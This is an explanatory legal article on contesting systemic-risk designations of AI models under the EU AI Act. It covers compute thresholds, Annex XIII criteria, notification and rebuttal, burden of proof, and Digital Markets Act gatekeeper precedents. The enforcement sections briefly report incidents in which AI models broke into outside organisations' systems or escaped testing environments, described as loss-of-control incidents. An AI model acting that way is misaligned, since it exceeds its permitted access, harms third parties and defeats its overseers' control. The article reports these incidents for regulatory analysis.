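# Contesting capability-based designations of AI models

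## What a capability-based designation is and what it triggers

A capability-based designation is a regulator's finding that a particular AI model is powerful enough to need stricter rules than other models. The regulator looks at what the model can do, or at indirect signs of it such as the amount of computation used in training. The European Union has the most developed procedure, while the United States acts through less formal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, the most capable models have the legal status of "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (systemic-risk status, for short), and their providers take on extra duties. The EU uses "classification" for every way a model can acquire this status and "designation" only for a decision by the European Commission about an individual model.

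In a hypothetical dispute, a company trains a model with somewhat less computation than the Act's threshold. In the company's tests, the model scores 58% on a set of programming tasks, against 80% for the best models on the market, and the company concludes that its model is well behind the frontier. The regulator runs the same tasks but lets the model execute code and try each task several times, and the model scores 77%. The company replies that the improvement comes from the regulator's test harness (the software, prompts, tools and settings used to run a model), and that its model still trails the best ones anyway. Both scores could be accurate. No dispute of this kind had become public by early December 2026, but the Act's definitions allow all of these arguments.

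### The definitions

Only a general-purpose AI model can have this status. *Article 3* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act defines such a model as one that has significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated by developers into a variety of other systems. The definition excludes models still in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

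Whether a model is general-purpose can itself be disputed. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) finds the Act ambiguous about biological models but argues that ESM3, a protein model, could count as general-purpose. It also argues that ESM3 meets many of the criteria the Act associates with systemic risk, partly because the preamble mentions lower barriers to weapons development. A provider of a specialised model would probably argue instead that its model is not general-purpose. If that argument succeeds, there is no need to assess how capable the model is.

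Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the recorded abilities of the leading general-purpose models. The definition contains no fixed score, so the threshold moves with the leading models. The European Commission's questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, refer to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". *Recital 111* of the Act's preamble justifies the definition on the grounds that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. What counts as particularly high changes quickly, and a fixed list of abilities would have covered more and more ordinary models as they caught up.

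Under a relative standard, a provider needs both its own results and its competitors', obtained under comparable test conditions, to determine its status. A model can also fall behind the frontier without changing, so Recital 111 allows a provider to ask the Commission to reassess whether a designated model still presents systemic risks.

Article 3(64) sets no margin for what counts as a match, so a model that scores 77% against another's 80% might or might not qualify. It also does not specify whether a model must match the others in all abilities or only in some. It is unclear which models belong in the comparison, though on a plain reading a laboratory's unreleased model does not, because the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes it until it reaches the market.

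Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. The risk must be able to spread at scale through the products built on the models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large.

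It is disputed whether a regulator that has shown a model's high-impact capabilities must also show separately that the model poses systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary for the status but not sufficient, and that the model must also exhibit systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. The paper concedes that the wording of the classification rule seems at first glance to point the other way. So does Recital 111, under which a model with high-impact capabilities "should be considered to present systemic risks". The wording favours the view that capabilities are enough, though a recital guides the reading of an article and cannot override it. If the paper is right, a provider could concede that its model is at the frontier and still argue that it poses no systemic risk.

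### Three grounds for the status

Under *Article 51* (European Commission edition), a model has the status if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In practice, the evidence concerns training compute, measured capability and market reach.

Compute is the easiest to count. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part). A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token of training text (a word or piece of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would then take 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, operations, just under the threshold. But the total also includes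 computation spent on synthetic data and fine-tuning, under Recital 111. Another 1.5 × 10^24 operations on those would bring the total to 1.05 × 10^25, and the presumption would apply.

Recital 111 describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" of capability. The threshold is fixed, but better algorithms keep reducing the compute a given ability requires. Over time, it will therefore miss some capable models that needed little compute and include others that used a lot but have since fallen behind. The Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25.

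The designation in the invented case is based on measured capability. Article 51 calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", and a model can qualify on test results even if its training compute is far below the threshold. When designating a model, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, reproduces online. They include the number of parameters, the training data, the kinds of input and output the model handles (such as biological sequences), benchmarks and evaluations, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Because tools are on the list, the company would have trouble dismissing the regulator's result merely on the ground that the model could execute code.

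Market reach is also a criterion in Annex XIII, though it has little to do with test scores. The annex presumes a high impact on the EU market once a provider has made its model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. The number of registered end-users also counts. A provider could therefore show that its model is not at the frontier and still face designation because so many firms depend on it. The provider could respond that Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, which a popular but mediocre model arguably lacks.

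### What the status costs

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has some duties. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Systemic-risk status adds a heavier set, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives in full:

- The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm.
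- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, without undue delay.
- It must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure behind it against attack.

A provider can rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance. One that does not must show the Commission some adequate alternative.

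The Commission can fine a provider only for intentional or negligent breaches, not for holding the status. *Article 101* in the European Commission's edition caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is therefore the ceiling for providers with a turnover below EUR 500 million, and it can be severe for a small developer. Separate grounds for a fine include supplying misleading information and refusing the Commission access to a model for an evaluation. The access rule covers general-purpose AI models with or without systemic-risk status, so a provider that refuses access because it disputes the status takes a considerable risk.

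Money may not be the largest exposure. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

### Who takes part

The provider is the company that develops the model and puts it on the market under its own name. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether to designate the model. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, does most of the technical and supervisory work. Article 3(47) treats any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, so the same institution tests a model and rules on it. This makes outside participants more important to a fair contest than their formal roles might suggest.

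The scientific panel is a body of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office and national authorities. It can issue a qualified alert, a formal warning about a model that may lead to designation. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In the same announcement, the Commission named Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. His subjects include model testing and evaluation.

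The EU courts in Luxembourg, the General Court and the Court of Justice, review what the Commission decides.

### Three questions about proof

Lawyers use three similar-sounding terms for the rules that govern a contest over evidence.

The party with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a landlord keeps part of a deposit because of a cracked window, the tenant says the crack was already there on the first day, and nobody took photographs. The tenant gets the money back if the landlord has to prove the damage, but not if the tenant has to prove that the crack was old. For the compute presumption, the provider bears the burden, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025), its comparison of the Commission's guidelines with an earlier working paper. The company in the invented case stayed under the threshold, so the Commission cannot rely on the presumption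 there.

The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be, which is a separate matter from who carries the burden of proof. A parent will keep a child home from school on a suspicion of appendicitis, but a surgeon will want much more evidence before operating. A gap of three points on one benchmark might meet a low standard but not a high one, so the standard matters as much to a provider as who carries the burden.

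The standard of review applies later, when a court reviews the regulator's decision, and it determines how closely the court examines that decision. When a student appeals an exam grade, for example, one school might have a second teacher mark the whole paper again, while another might check only that the first teacher followed the marking scheme and added up correctly, so that a harsh but defensible grade survives. Article 101 gives the Court of Justice the first, fuller kind of power over fines, which it may cancel, reduce or increase, but does not extend that power to the decision that a model has systemic-risk status.

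### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties took effect a year before the AI Office could enforce them. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025 for models placed on the market on or after that date, and generally have until 2 August 2027 for older models. During the first year, the AI Office could only engage with providers informally. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says that from 2 August 2026 "the office can compel". It can request information and access to models, require providers to mitigate risks, and impose fines. The European Commission still describes technical compliance dialogues, its talks with providers about their practices, as the first tool of choice, and keeps the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

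An implementing regulation in force since 10 August sets procedural rules for access to models for evaluation, the choice of independent experts and the conduct of proceedings that may end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* without naming the companies. More than 30 firms had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models were also asked how they protect their models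 from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. If a firm does not answer, the Commission can send a further request, and a firm that still does not answer risks a fine.

A provider's status already affected what the Office asked, although none of this was a dispute about status. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, adds that the Office now expects companies to have checked for themselves whether they meet the criteria for systemic risk.

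The requests came after several incidents in which AI models had broken into outside organisations' systems, and the Commission's tone hardened over the following weeks. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, noted doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Article 3(63) excludes models still in development, which lends those doubts some support. However, Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to deal with risks arising from development as well as from release and use.

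## The EU routes to systemic-risk status and their deadlines

The remedies available to a provider that wants to contest systemic-risk status depend on how its model acquired that status. *Article 52* in the European Commission's edition of the Act sets out three routes. A provider can notify the Commission that its model meets the legal condition. The Commission can designate a model whose provider was required to notify and did not. It can also designate a model on the criteria in Annex XIII, even if the provider was not required to notify. The starting dates in the table below come from the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

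| Route | Trigger | Evidence used | When the duties begin | Available challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification, Article 52(1) | The model crosses the compute threshold, or the provider learns that it will | The provider's estimate of training compute | When the model meets the condition | Rebuttal filed with the notification; court action if the Commission rejects it |
| Designation for failure to notify, Article 52(1) | The Commission becomes aware of a model that the provider should have notified | Compute figures that the Commission obtains or estimates | When the model met the condition, possibly long before the decision | Comments before the decision; court action; no express right to request reassessment |
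| Designation on the Annex XIII criteria, Article 52(4) | The Commission's own initiative, or a qualified alert | Seven criteria, including benchmarks and evaluations | When the Commission informs the provider of its decision | Comments before the decision; court action; request for reassessment after six months |

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that reads the Act differently can expect a dispute.

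### Notification by the provider

A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after its model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Providers usually know before the model meets the condition, because they allocate computing resources before training a large model. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, the two-week limit starts then.

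The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier arithmetic needs 9 × 10^24 operations for the main run and 1.5 × 10^24 for synthetic data and fine-tuning. If the company approves the whole plan on 1 March, it can foresee a total of 1.05 × 10^25 and has until 15 March to notify, even if training lasts into the summer. If it first plans only the main run and decides on the extra work on 1 September, it has until 15 September.

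A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting training compute, because the Commission treats everything the same provider does to a model after the main training run starts as part of one lifecycle. Further training can therefore take a model over the threshold months after it was placed on the market.

The notification should state the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how the provider calculated it, including any approximations. An annex to the Commission's guidelines covers a hardware-based approach, which uses the chips and their running time, and an architecture-based approach, which uses the model's design and training data. Near the threshold, the Commission can learn more from the description than from the figure, since 1.04 × 10^25 rounds to 1.0 × 10^25.

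A provider does not have to include benchmark scores in its notification, but they matter if it wants to file a rebuttal. The rebuttal must accompany the notification, so the same two-week limit applies. A company that notifies before training has no model to test yet, so the Commission accepts forecasts of test results.

Filing a rebuttal does not suspend the extra duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the provider. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, so even a provider that wins may have to comply for a long time. The Commission can also designate the same model later under the Annex XIII criteria.

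### Designation for failure to notify

If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that it was not notified of, Article 52(1) allows it to designate the model itself. In its guidelines, the Commission describes this as a power over providers that breached their duty to notify and adds that it may fine them. The systemic-risk duties date back to the day the model met the condition, so a provider could learn in December that it should have been assessing risks and reporting serious incidents since June.

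This provider also has the fewest remedies. A rebuttal has to come with a notification, and the provider sent none. It is unclear from Article 52 whether a late notification would restore the chance to rebut. The right to request reassessment covers only designations under Article 52(4). The provider could argue for a wider reading because recital 111 mentions reassessment for designated models in general, but that argument is probably weak against the article's explicit wording. The provider can still comment before the decision, under general EU law, and go to court afterwards.

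A company therefore has reason to check which paragraph a designation decision cites. Suppose the company in the invented dispute left synthetic data out of its compute estimate. If the Commission includes it and the total exceeds 10^25, the Commission can treat the model as one the company should have notified, backdate the company's duties and possibly fine it. If the total stays below the threshold, the Commission has to rely on Annex XIII, and the duties begin only when it informs the company. The company might gain more from carefully auditing its compute records than from disputing the 77% score.

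The Commission first has to find out that a provider failed to notify. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which The Future Society and other organisations told EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results. Without that capacity, the Commission will probably catch mainly the obvious cases, such as a large model whose developer has published its size and the amount of training data.

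### Designation on the Annex XIII criteria

To decide whether a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities, the Commission must take seven criteria into account. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, reproduces them in full. In shortened form, they are:

- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens;
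- (c) the training compute, either in operations or through other variables such as the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training;
- (d) the kinds of input and output, including specific types such as biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each modality (text, images and so on);
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including the number of tasks it can do without additional training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to;
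- (f) its reach in the internal market, including the presumption at 10,000 business users;
- (g) the number of registered end-users.

Capability tests are relevant mainly under criterion (e), which covers more than test scores. Evidence of how well a model handles an unfamiliar task, or how long it works without human help, would also be relevant. Criterion (d) involves tests less directly. It refers to thresholds for each modality, which suggests that the Commission should compare an image generator with the best image generators, not with language models. The annex does not specify those thresholds.

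Criteria (a) to (c) mostly describe what went into the model. The Commission can use them when a developer publishes few test results, and under (c) it can infer compute from electricity use. But these criteria are weak evidence of how well the developer used those resources. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in ability, so a provider has good reason to object if the Commission relies on size despite trustworthy test results to the contrary.

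Under Recital 111, the Commission makes an "overall assessment" of the criteria. The annex assigns them no weights and doesn't set a minimum number that a model must meet. This flexibility helps the Commission in the invented case. Even if the company discredits the 77% score, the model's 9 × 10^24 operations are still 90% of the threshold and count under criterion (c). But the Commission must consider the whole list, so the provider could challenge a decision solely because it relied on one benchmark and ignored the other criteria.

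Article 52(4) sets no deadline for designation, so the Commission can act years after a model's release. The article also provides no transition period, and the provider must comply once the Commission informs it of the designation. Because a proper risk assessment takes time to prepare, a company that expects a designation would do well to start one while it is still contesting the status.

### How the scientific panel adopts a qualified alert

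The Commission can begin an Annex XIII designation on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Under *Article 90* in the European Commission's edition, the panel may issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. Because an alert requires only suspicion, it is not a finding that the model has high-impact capabilities.

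*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which set up the panel, contains the detailed procedure. Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative at any time. If at least three members ask, the chair may have the panel's secretariat organise a hearing with stakeholders to gather evidence. The secretariat then publishes the list of participants and the conclusions. A provider could present its test results at such a hearing, but it has no right to demand one.

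Obtaining confidential information is harder. A rapporteur, the member responsible for a task, can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request documents from a provider, but only if at least a third of the members authorise it (20 on a panel of 60). The AI Office has two weeks from a complete request to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. Only the rapporteur and the two contributors the regulation provides for each task may see the information, so most members would have to vote on an alert without seeing the confidential evidence behind it.

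An alert needs at least a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 out of 60. The panel's rules of procedure must also cover voting by silence, in which a proposal passes unless members object in time. Those rules determine whether the panel can adopt an alert this way, so a provider facing an alert has reason to check them. The regulation gives the provider no right to comment before the vote.

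The alert must state the reasons and the relevant facts, and name a contact point at the provider. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or require the provider to take measures. If it decides on none of these, it closes the alert. The process may take longer if the Office asks for more information to complete the alert. Before acting, the Office must inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states are represented. Designating the model still requires a separate Commission decision on the Annex XIII criteria.

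The Act appears to contain a drafting error about alerts. Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about a concrete risk, although an alert that a model meets the Article 51 conditions would be a more natural basis for designation. Article 51 contains no such restriction, and *Recital 163* in Mishcon de Reya's edition treats both kinds of suspicion as reasons for follow-up. A provider could raise the point but would gain little, since the Commission can designate a model without any alert.

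The panel has had little time to use the procedure, and the European Commission had announced no qualified alert by early December. The panel's experts were appointed in June 2026 and first met in person on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. By then the panel had contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents, and it was still defining its initial work on evaluations. The Commission lists advice on classification and evaluation methods among the panel's main tasks.

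### Whether a test score triggers the duty to notify

Under Article 52(1), the duty to notify depends on a model having high-impact capabilities, which benchmarks can help to establish. Read literally, the article would give a company two weeks to notify once its tests showed that its model matched the most advanced models, however little compute the model took to train.

The Commission reads the duty more narrowly. In its guidelines, it links notification to requirements that lead to a presumption of high-impact capabilities. According to a footnote, there are only two such requirements without a delegated act. These are the 10^25 threshold and a separate compute threshold for companies that modify another provider's high-impact model. Under this reading, a test score alone does not trigger the duty, no matter who ran the test.

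This is the more workable reading, because no legal act specifies which benchmarks count or what score is high enough, and a company could hardly tell when a two-week deadline starts if the event that triggers it is undefined. But it leaves a gap, because the Commission also writes that a model has the status, and its provider has the duties, from the moment the model meets either condition in Article 51. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations that matched the most capable models might then have systemic-risk status with no notification due and no decision by the Commission.

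In practice, the Commission would probably designate such a model under Annex XIII, and the duties would begin with that decision. Providers still have reason to be careful, because the AI Office expects companies to have checked for themselves whether they meet the criteria, as Mätzler reported, and the Court of Justice could prefer the literal reading. A provider that had relied on the Commission's own guidelines would at least have a good defence against a fine, because a fine requires intent or negligence.

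A delegated act could close the gap. The Commission can add benchmarks and indicators under the same power that lets it amend the compute threshold, and Article 52(4) separately empowers it to update Annex XIII. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has laid some of the technical groundwork by coordinating a pool of experts from September 2024 to June 2025 to develop methods for categorising models. According to the European Commission (2025), this work produced six reports, including one on compute thresholds, and informed the guidelines.

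The Commission has since made the review of the compute threshold a priority for 2026 and put the criteria for systemic risk on a "de-prioritised" list, according to an internal note seen by the news service MLex and described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It was unclear whether this ruled out adopting the criteria in 2026. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the threshold reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

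The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the Act on 8 July 2026. The European Commission's consolidated text shows no change to Article 52 or the threshold. No new compute threshold, delegated act on benchmarks or revised guidelines had become public by early December.

Because of the delay, more ordinary models pass the old threshold, and their providers have to notify the Commission and then argue that the models are not among the most advanced. A higher threshold would spare many of them that argument. If benchmarks were added, a score could start the two-week period by itself. Providers would then need to know the exact test conditions in advance, including the tools and the number of attempts. Otherwise, two companies with equally capable models could reach opposite conclusions about whether they had to notify.

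### The public list and designations so far

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure publication of a list of models with systemic risk and to keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. It sets no date for the first version. By early December 2026, no list had appeared on the Commission's public pages, and the Commission had announced no designation under Article 52(1) or Article 52(4). The only enforcement steps it had made public were information requests.

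Some models almost certainly have the status already, because a model above the compute threshold acquires it without a designation. Mätzler's description of the AI Office's additional questions to providers of models with systemic risk also suggests that the office has identified some. Confidentiality may justify withholding the name of a model that a company has notified before training and not yet announced, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the name of one already on sale.

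Without the list, it is hard for outsiders to judge how the system is working, because they cannot see which models have the status or whether any provider has filed a rebuttal. A model that is not publicly known to have the status might have avoided it through a successful rebuttal, or its provider might never have notified the Commission. Even a complete list would answer only some of these questions, because Article 52(6) does not require the Commission to publish how each model acquired the status or its reasons for accepting a rebuttal.

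## Who must prove what, and how convincingly

The burden of proof depends on whether a model is above or below the compute threshold of 10^25 operations. Above it, the provider has to persuade the Commission that its model should not have systemic-risk status. Below it, the Commission has to establish the grounds for designating the model under Annex XIII. Test evidence is often ambiguous, like the 58% and 77% scores in the invented dispute, so who bears the burden could decide a case.

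### The burden above and below the threshold

The European Commission writes in paragraph 34 of its guidelines that the provider should bear "the burden of adducing evidence" against the compute presumption. No article of the AI Act allocates the burden so explicitly, but Article 52 has much the same effect. A provider may present arguments "to demonstrate" that its model exceptionally does not present systemic risks. The Commission must reject them if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider has not shown that the model lacks such risks, so the model keeps its systemic-risk status if the evidence is inconclusive.

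The presumption applies only if the model exceeded 10^25 operations, and the Commission can't use it to prove that fact. The provider's own notification usually settles the question. But if the company in the invented dispute left synthetic data out of its total and the Commission thinks it belongs there, the Commission has to establish the higher figure before it can rely on the presumption.

No presumption about capability applies to a designation based on the Annex XIII criteria. The annex's presumption about business users concerns only market impact. Under Article 51, the status depends on a decision that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities, and the Commission must base that decision on evidence. It must also give reasons, and a provider's failure to prove the opposite is not a reason. EU competition law likewise places the burden of proving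 an infringement on the authority, as Schrepel (2026) points out in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*.

The Act sets no standard of proof for these designations. In merger control, where the Commission also has to draw conclusions from uncertain evidence, the Court of Justice ruled in *Commission v CK Telecoms* (2023) that the Commission must show that its conclusion is more likely than not to be correct. That standard is a sensible starting point for Annex XIII too, though no court has yet said so.

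The company trained its model with 9 × 10^24 operations, so a tie between the two test results favours the company. With another 1.5 × 10^24 operations of fine-tuning, the same tie would favour the Commission, even if the extra training hardly changed what the model can do.

### The origin of the word "manifestly"

Article 52(2) requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" from the provider. In paragraph 37 of the guidelines, the Commission adds that the arguments must be "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The word "manifestly", which is not in Article 52(2), comes from Article 3(5) of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 law on large digital platforms, which lets a platform company contest a similar presumption. The Commission's sentence about the burden of adducing evidence also closely follows a recital of that law, which the General Court of the European Union quoted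 in *Bytedance v Commission* (2024).

| Point | Digital Markets Act, Article 3(5) | AI Act, Article 52 | Commission's AI guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company files | "Sufficiently substantiated arguments" | The same phrase | The same phrase |
| What the arguments must do | "Demonstrate" that the company exceptionally does not qualify; "manifestly call into question" the presumptions | "Demonstrate" that the model exceptionally does not present systemic risks | "Manifestly" call the presumption into question |
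| If the arguments are good enough | The Commission may open a market investigation | The Commission accepts the rebuttal | The status ends once the Commission informs the provider |
| Time for the Commission to decide | 45 working days | No deadline | No deadline |

The guidelines are not binding, so a provider can argue that the Commission has added a condition the legislature left out. How much that matters depends on what "manifestly" means, and the main case on that question concerns TikTok.

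### ByteDance's attempt to rebut a presumption

The Digital Markets Act imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, provide an important gateway between businesses and users, and have an entrenched and durable position. All of this is hard to measure, so the law presumes each requirement from figures:

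- The company has a significant impact if its EU turnover was at least EUR 7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or its market value was at least EUR 75 billion in the last one. It must also offer the same service in at least three member states.
- The service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- The position is entrenched and durable if the service reached those user numbers in each of the last three years.

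ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, notified the Commission on 3 July 2023. It denied that TikTok had met the three-year threshold and argued that it had rebutted the presumptions in any case. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July and received a reply on 2 August. On 5 September it designated ByteDance without opening a market investigation. TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022, almost three times the threshold, and ByteDance no longer disputed the figures by the time the case reached the General Court. The outcome therefore depended on whether ByteDance had rebutted the presumptions.

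ByteDance argued that its market value came mainly from China, while its EU turnover was below EUR 7.5 billion. The Commission dismissed the turnover as irrelevant because the company had met the alternative threshold for market value. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, the General Court found that the Commission was wrong to do so, because low EU turnover could help to show that a company had only a limited presence in Europe. ByteDance still lost on this point because it had not shown that it was unable to use wealth from elsewhere to strengthen TikTok's position in the EU.

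ByteDance also pointed to "multi-homing", using several platforms in parallel, as evidence that users were not locked in. The General Court considered this common among social networks. Many people already had Facebook and Instagram accounts when TikTok arrived, so they could be expected to keep them. ByteDance further argued that rivals had quickly copied its short-video format, but TikTok had kept growing.

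The parties also disagreed about the standard of proof. ByteDance argued that doubts or *prima facie* evidence (evidence that is sufficient unless someone answers it) should be enough for a market investigation. In July 2024 the General Court rejected this because of the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly". It held that a company's evidence must undermine the presumptions with "a high degree of plausibility" but need not disprove them definitively. The court did not quantify that degree.

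The court was more lenient about the type of evidence. The Commission may not reject an argument merely because it isn't expressed in figures, as long as it relates directly to a presumption. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the presumption of an entrenched position would be impossible to rebut in practice, since the only admissible evidence would be the number of years in which the company had met the thresholds. The same reasoning would help an AI provider explain why its model needed a large amount of compute to achieve ordinary results.

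ByteDance, which had already failed to get its designation suspended, appealed to the Court of Justice in case C-627/24 P. At the hearing on 12 May 2026, it argued that it only had to "call into question" its status, not prove it wrong (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*). It said that Article 3(5) contains a strict test for a company that wants to escape designation outright and a lighter one for a company that wants an investigation, and that the General Court had merged the two. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission replied that there was only one test and that the burden stayed with the company even during an investigation.

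Much of the hearing was about multi-homing. ByteDance's lawyer told the 15 judges that 70–80% of TikTok's users also used several other platforms (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). The Commission's lawyer answered that particular groups of users might still depend on TikTok. A provider that relies on average benchmark scores could face a similar reply, since a model can be mediocre on average and still match the leading models in one dangerous field.

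On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice, delivered an opinion proposing to dismiss the appeal. The opinion is not binding and covers only the parts of the case on which the Court requested it. According to Schrepel, Biondi kept the "high degree of plausibility" standard and described the necessary arguments as "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses", but called the General Court's use of "exceptionally" unfortunate. He also thought that the Commission must open an investigation once a company meets the standard, even though the law uses only the word "may". In his view, the company must submit all its rebuttal evidence with the notification. The Court of Justice had not ruled by early December 2026.

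### Gatekeeper rebuttals that succeeded

Apple's messaging service iMessage also met the gatekeeper thresholds. In September 2023, the Commission opened a market investigation into Apple's objections, and about five months later it decided not to designate the service. It had rejected ByteDance's arguments roughly nine weeks after the company's notification. As Wolters Kluwer notes, every service that underwent such an investigation avoided designation. The others were Microsoft's search engine Bing, its advertising service and its browser Edge. Samsung's browser avoided designation without an investigation because the Commission accepted the company's arguments.

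These outcomes suggest that an investigation can greatly affect the result once a company gets past the first hurdle. They don't show that the hurdle is low, since the Commission investigated only the cases it found plausible.

Opera, a rival browser company, challenged the Commission's decision not to designate Microsoft for Edge, but the General Court upheld that decision on 2 September 2026, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026). Although Edge had met the thresholds, the court found that Microsoft had "put forward sufficiently substantiated arguments", as quoted in Thurrott's *EU General Court Confirms That Microsoft Edge is Not a Gatekeeper*. The headline of PPC Land's *opera loses edge gatekeeper case as court cites 5 8 browser usage* (2026) refers to a usage figure of 5.8%. Edge comes with Windows, so it can easily have millions of users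 without being very important to businesses. A mediocre model that used a lot of compute would similarly have a high figure that overstates its capabilities.

A presumption doesn't excuse the Commission from looking at recent evidence either. In June 2026 the General Court annulled the designation of Meta as regards Facebook Marketplace. According to PwC's *Digital Markets Act*, the Commission had relied only on data from the three years before the designation and ignored changes that took effect in late July 2023. It also hadn't explained its reasoning well enough for Meta to understand it or for the courts to review it. The ruling had little practical effect, because the Commission had removed Marketplace's status a year earlier, as Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026) explains. Out-of-date evidence is a bigger problem for AI models, because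 the frontier can move a long way in a few months.

### Whether the gatekeeper test fits AI models

One reason to apply the same test is that Article 52(2) of the AI Act repeats most of the first part of Article 3(5), including "exceptionally", and courts tend to read the same phrase in related laws in the same way. Another is that if mere doubt were enough, nearly every provider above the threshold could raise some, since every model does badly on some benchmark. The AI Office would then have to prove each model's capability, so the presumption would save it no work.

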